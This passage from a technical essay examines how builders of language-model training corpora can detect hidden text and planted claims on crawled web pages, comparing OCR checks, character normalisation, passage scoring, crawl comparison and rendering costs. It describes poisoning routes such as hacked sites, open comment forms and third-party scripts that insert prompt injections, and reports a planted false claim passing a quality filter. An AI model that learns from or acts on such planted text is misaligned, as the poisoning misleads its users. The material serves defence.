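If the crawler saved a visibility label with each passage, the builder could keep some text that fails the test, such as collapsed FAQ answers and short screen-reader labels. The builder could still drop long off-screen paragraphs, which have few legitimate uses. Khodayari and colleagues used their tests only to count hidden instructions, and no one seems to have trained a model on text filtered this way.

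One method is to take a screenshot of the page and run text recognition on it. This leaves out any text a person can't see, however it was hidden. But it also leaves out collapsed sections that a reader could open, and text recognition makes its own mistakes, such as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

It is safer to keep the extractor's text and use the picture only to check it. If recognition gets 1% of characters wrong, a sixty-word paragraph of about 300 letters has about three wrong letters, and at least 57 of its words should still match. A hidden paragraph would match only through common words such as "the", so a program can easily separate the two cases. There don't seem to be any published figures for the cost of checking a whole crawl this way. *The Silent Spill* describes a cheaper pipeline that uses text recognition or closer inspection only if a page has very little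 readable text or its address looks suspicious.

Normalising characters means replacing unusual characters with standard ones or removing them. It takes little compute and works on extracted text, so builders can apply it to corpora they already have. However, NFKC, a common Unicode normalisation, leaves zero-width characters in place and turns 10² into 102, which is bad for a corpus containing mathematics. A narrower rule would delete invisible characters except those that a writing system or an emoji needs, including the tag characters in the flag emoji of Scotland and Wales. The program should count the characters it deletes, because a large number is a good reason for a person to look at the page.

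Scoring passages separately prevents a bad paragraph from passing the filter just because the rest of the article is good. This works well against gibberish, whose score is no longer averaged with that of 760 good words, but it is much weaker against well-written false claims. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a page with a planted comment that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 0.003 on Dolma 3's quality classifier, well above the cut-off of 0.00001 for the page's topic. Scoring the comment alone might have given a different result, but the classifier measures style, not truth.

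Small errors also add up when a filter makes many decisions per page. If a classifier wrongly rejects 2% of good paragraphs, an article of 20 paragraphs has a 33% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). Tables, code, references and short lines such as "Serves four" are most at risk. decruft scores blocks of a page to find boilerplate and removes those that score below zero, but it exempts code, footnotes and author details near the main text. A passage filter for training data would need similar exemptions.

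### Proposals for pages that accept reader comments

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the data pipeline, but they tested none of them. They designed the changes for reader comments, which visitors can see, but some would also help against hidden text.

Comment-aware extraction would treat reader comments separately from the article. The extractor could remove them all, or the pipeline could apply separate quality or recency filters to them. Trafilatura already has a setting that removes comments, but using it could also discard most of the text on forums and question-and-answer sites, which visitors write. Neither option would affect text that a site owner or intruder hides in the article.

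Provenance-aware filtering would flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight in training. If Graf and colleagues' counts of pages with comments and of comment forms open to anyone apply to the same crawl, this would affect about 0.8% of pages, so it would lose little data. It would not help against a hacked site that has no comment form.

Comparing crawls over time would flag pages where user-submitted text has appeared since an earlier crawl. This is the most promising of the three methods for hidden text, because a builder could extend it to flag any new passage in an old article, including an intruder's paragraph with ordinary wording.

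Based on Khodayari and colleagues' figures on persistence, comparing copies three months apart would have flagged only about 7% of the affected pages with archived copies, and comparing copies a year apart about 34%. The method misses text that was there from the start, and it needs two captures of the same page. It would also flag many harmless updates, so it works better for choosing pages to examine than for deleting text.

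Graf and colleagues also suggest that websites require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that look for repetitive comments. WordPress alone could make a large difference, because it ran on 85% of the pages with comments and 79% of those where people could post without an account.

The only measure they tested that could work as a defence was rewriting pages with a language model, and most planted claims survived it.

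### How search engines handle hidden text

Search engines have dealt with the same problem for much longer. In August 2013, Search Engine Roundtable's *All Of Google's Manual Actions For Search Spam* listed hidden text among the offences for which Google's staff could penalise a site. Google's current spam policy still forbids hidden text, and Google now also counts attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results as spam.

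Google's rule on hidden text depends on why the text is hidden. Google enforces it with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from search results. Anyone can report a site, and the policy describes how owners can appeal some penalties.

The policy also warns site owners that hackers may use CSS or HTML to add hidden text or links that search engines can read but people may not notice. Hackers may also use cloaking, which makes the hack harder for the owner to find. Poisoning training data through a respected site is very similar. Excluding the whole site would penalize the hacked site's owner and lose good text, so a corpus builder would do better to drop the affected pages or use captures from before the break-in.

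Corpus builders can adopt Google's distinction between honest and deceptive hiding, but they lack some of Google's advantages. Site owners depend on search traffic, so the threat of a lower rank changes what they do. Few owners would notice if a training corpus left them out, and some would prefer to be excluded. Google can also penalise a page after indexing it, whereas removing a page from a corpus helps only models trained afterwards.

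### What it costs to render pages

The main objection to rendering is that it is too expensive for billions of pages. Goel and colleagues measured the difference by crawling 50,000 pages from 100 sites with several crawlers, using a recorded copy so that each crawler saw the same pages.

| Crawler | Pages per second per server | Servers needed for two billion pages in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Static, fetching all linked files | 96 | 8 |
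| Sprinter, which uses a browser for some pages | 31 | 25 |
| Chrome with scripts switched off | 13 | 59 |
| Chrome | 6 | 129 |

The last column is a simple calculation that ignores failed pages and delays on the live web. Crawlers that download only the HTML, such as Common Crawl's, are faster. Goel and colleagues cite some that download more than 1,000 pages per server, presumably per second.

These speeds are for crawling, which is a separate job from extracting text from stored HTML. As a rough guide to the speed of static processing, each worker in Khodayari and colleagues' search downloaded and searched roughly ten stored pages per second, though the search matched phrases and didn't extract articles.

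*Web Price Extraction* (2026) cites measurements in which starting the browser took about 13% of the time, rendering the page 85% and extracting the data 2%. Testing which text is visible would therefore probably add little time once a browser has loaded the page. Switching scripts off roughly doubles Chrome's speed, according to Goel and colleagues, but the browser then displays noscript text and leaves out articles that scripts would load.

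A company that trains large models could afford 129 servers for a month. The expense is a bigger obstacle for a non-profit such as Common Crawl, whose pages most open corpora depend on. More computing power can't recover the stylesheets that older crawls didn't save, so rendering is mainly a defence for future crawls.

Sprinter runs a browser on a small, carefully chosen part of each site and reuses the results to work out which files the other pages need. It never laid out about 85% of the 50,000 pages. It would be a fast way to collect the stylesheets for a later audit, but it doesn't determine what a visitor can see.

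The idea behind Sprinter might still carry over, because pages on the same site share much of their code. On the median site in Goel and colleagues' first sample, 72% of the script files appeared on more than one page. If stylesheets are shared in the same way, a corpus builder could render a few pages per site and record which class names hide text. The extractor could then drop text with those classes from the rest of the site without a browser. Nobody seems to have tried this for training data. It would work badly on small sites, and Sprinter needed at least 20 pages per site to beat an ordinary browser crawl. The half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched had 48 pages per host on average, but a few very large sites probably raise that average a lot.

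Another option is to render only suspicious pages. A fast program could flag pages with invisible characters, inline hiding styles, or passages added since the last crawl. If it flagged 1% of two billion pages, one server running Chrome would need about 39 days to render them. It would miss paragraphs that only a stylesheet hides, so the builder would also need to render a random sample of the unflagged pages to estimate how many such paragraphs it missed.

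### Text that a rendered crawl lets in

Replacing the static crawl with a rendered one removes hidden text only if the crawler checks visibility. It also adds text that appears only when a browser loads the page. Some of this is valuable, such as articles that scripts load. The rest includes cookie notices, chat windows, lists of recommended stories and text left in advertising slots, though none of the text that Graf and colleagues found in those slots came from advertisers.

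A rendered crawl also lets more people add text. Many sites run scripts from outside companies, and anyone who controls such a script can add text to every page that loads it. Unit 42 has found scripts that insert prompt injections.

A cautious builder could keep only passages that are both in the static HTML and visible on the rendered page. This would exclude both hidden text and text that appears only after rendering, but it would also drop every article that a script loads. Zhang's comparison of static and rendered fetches suggests that this loss could be large. The builder could make an exception for pages whose static HTML contains no article and accept the extra risk on those.
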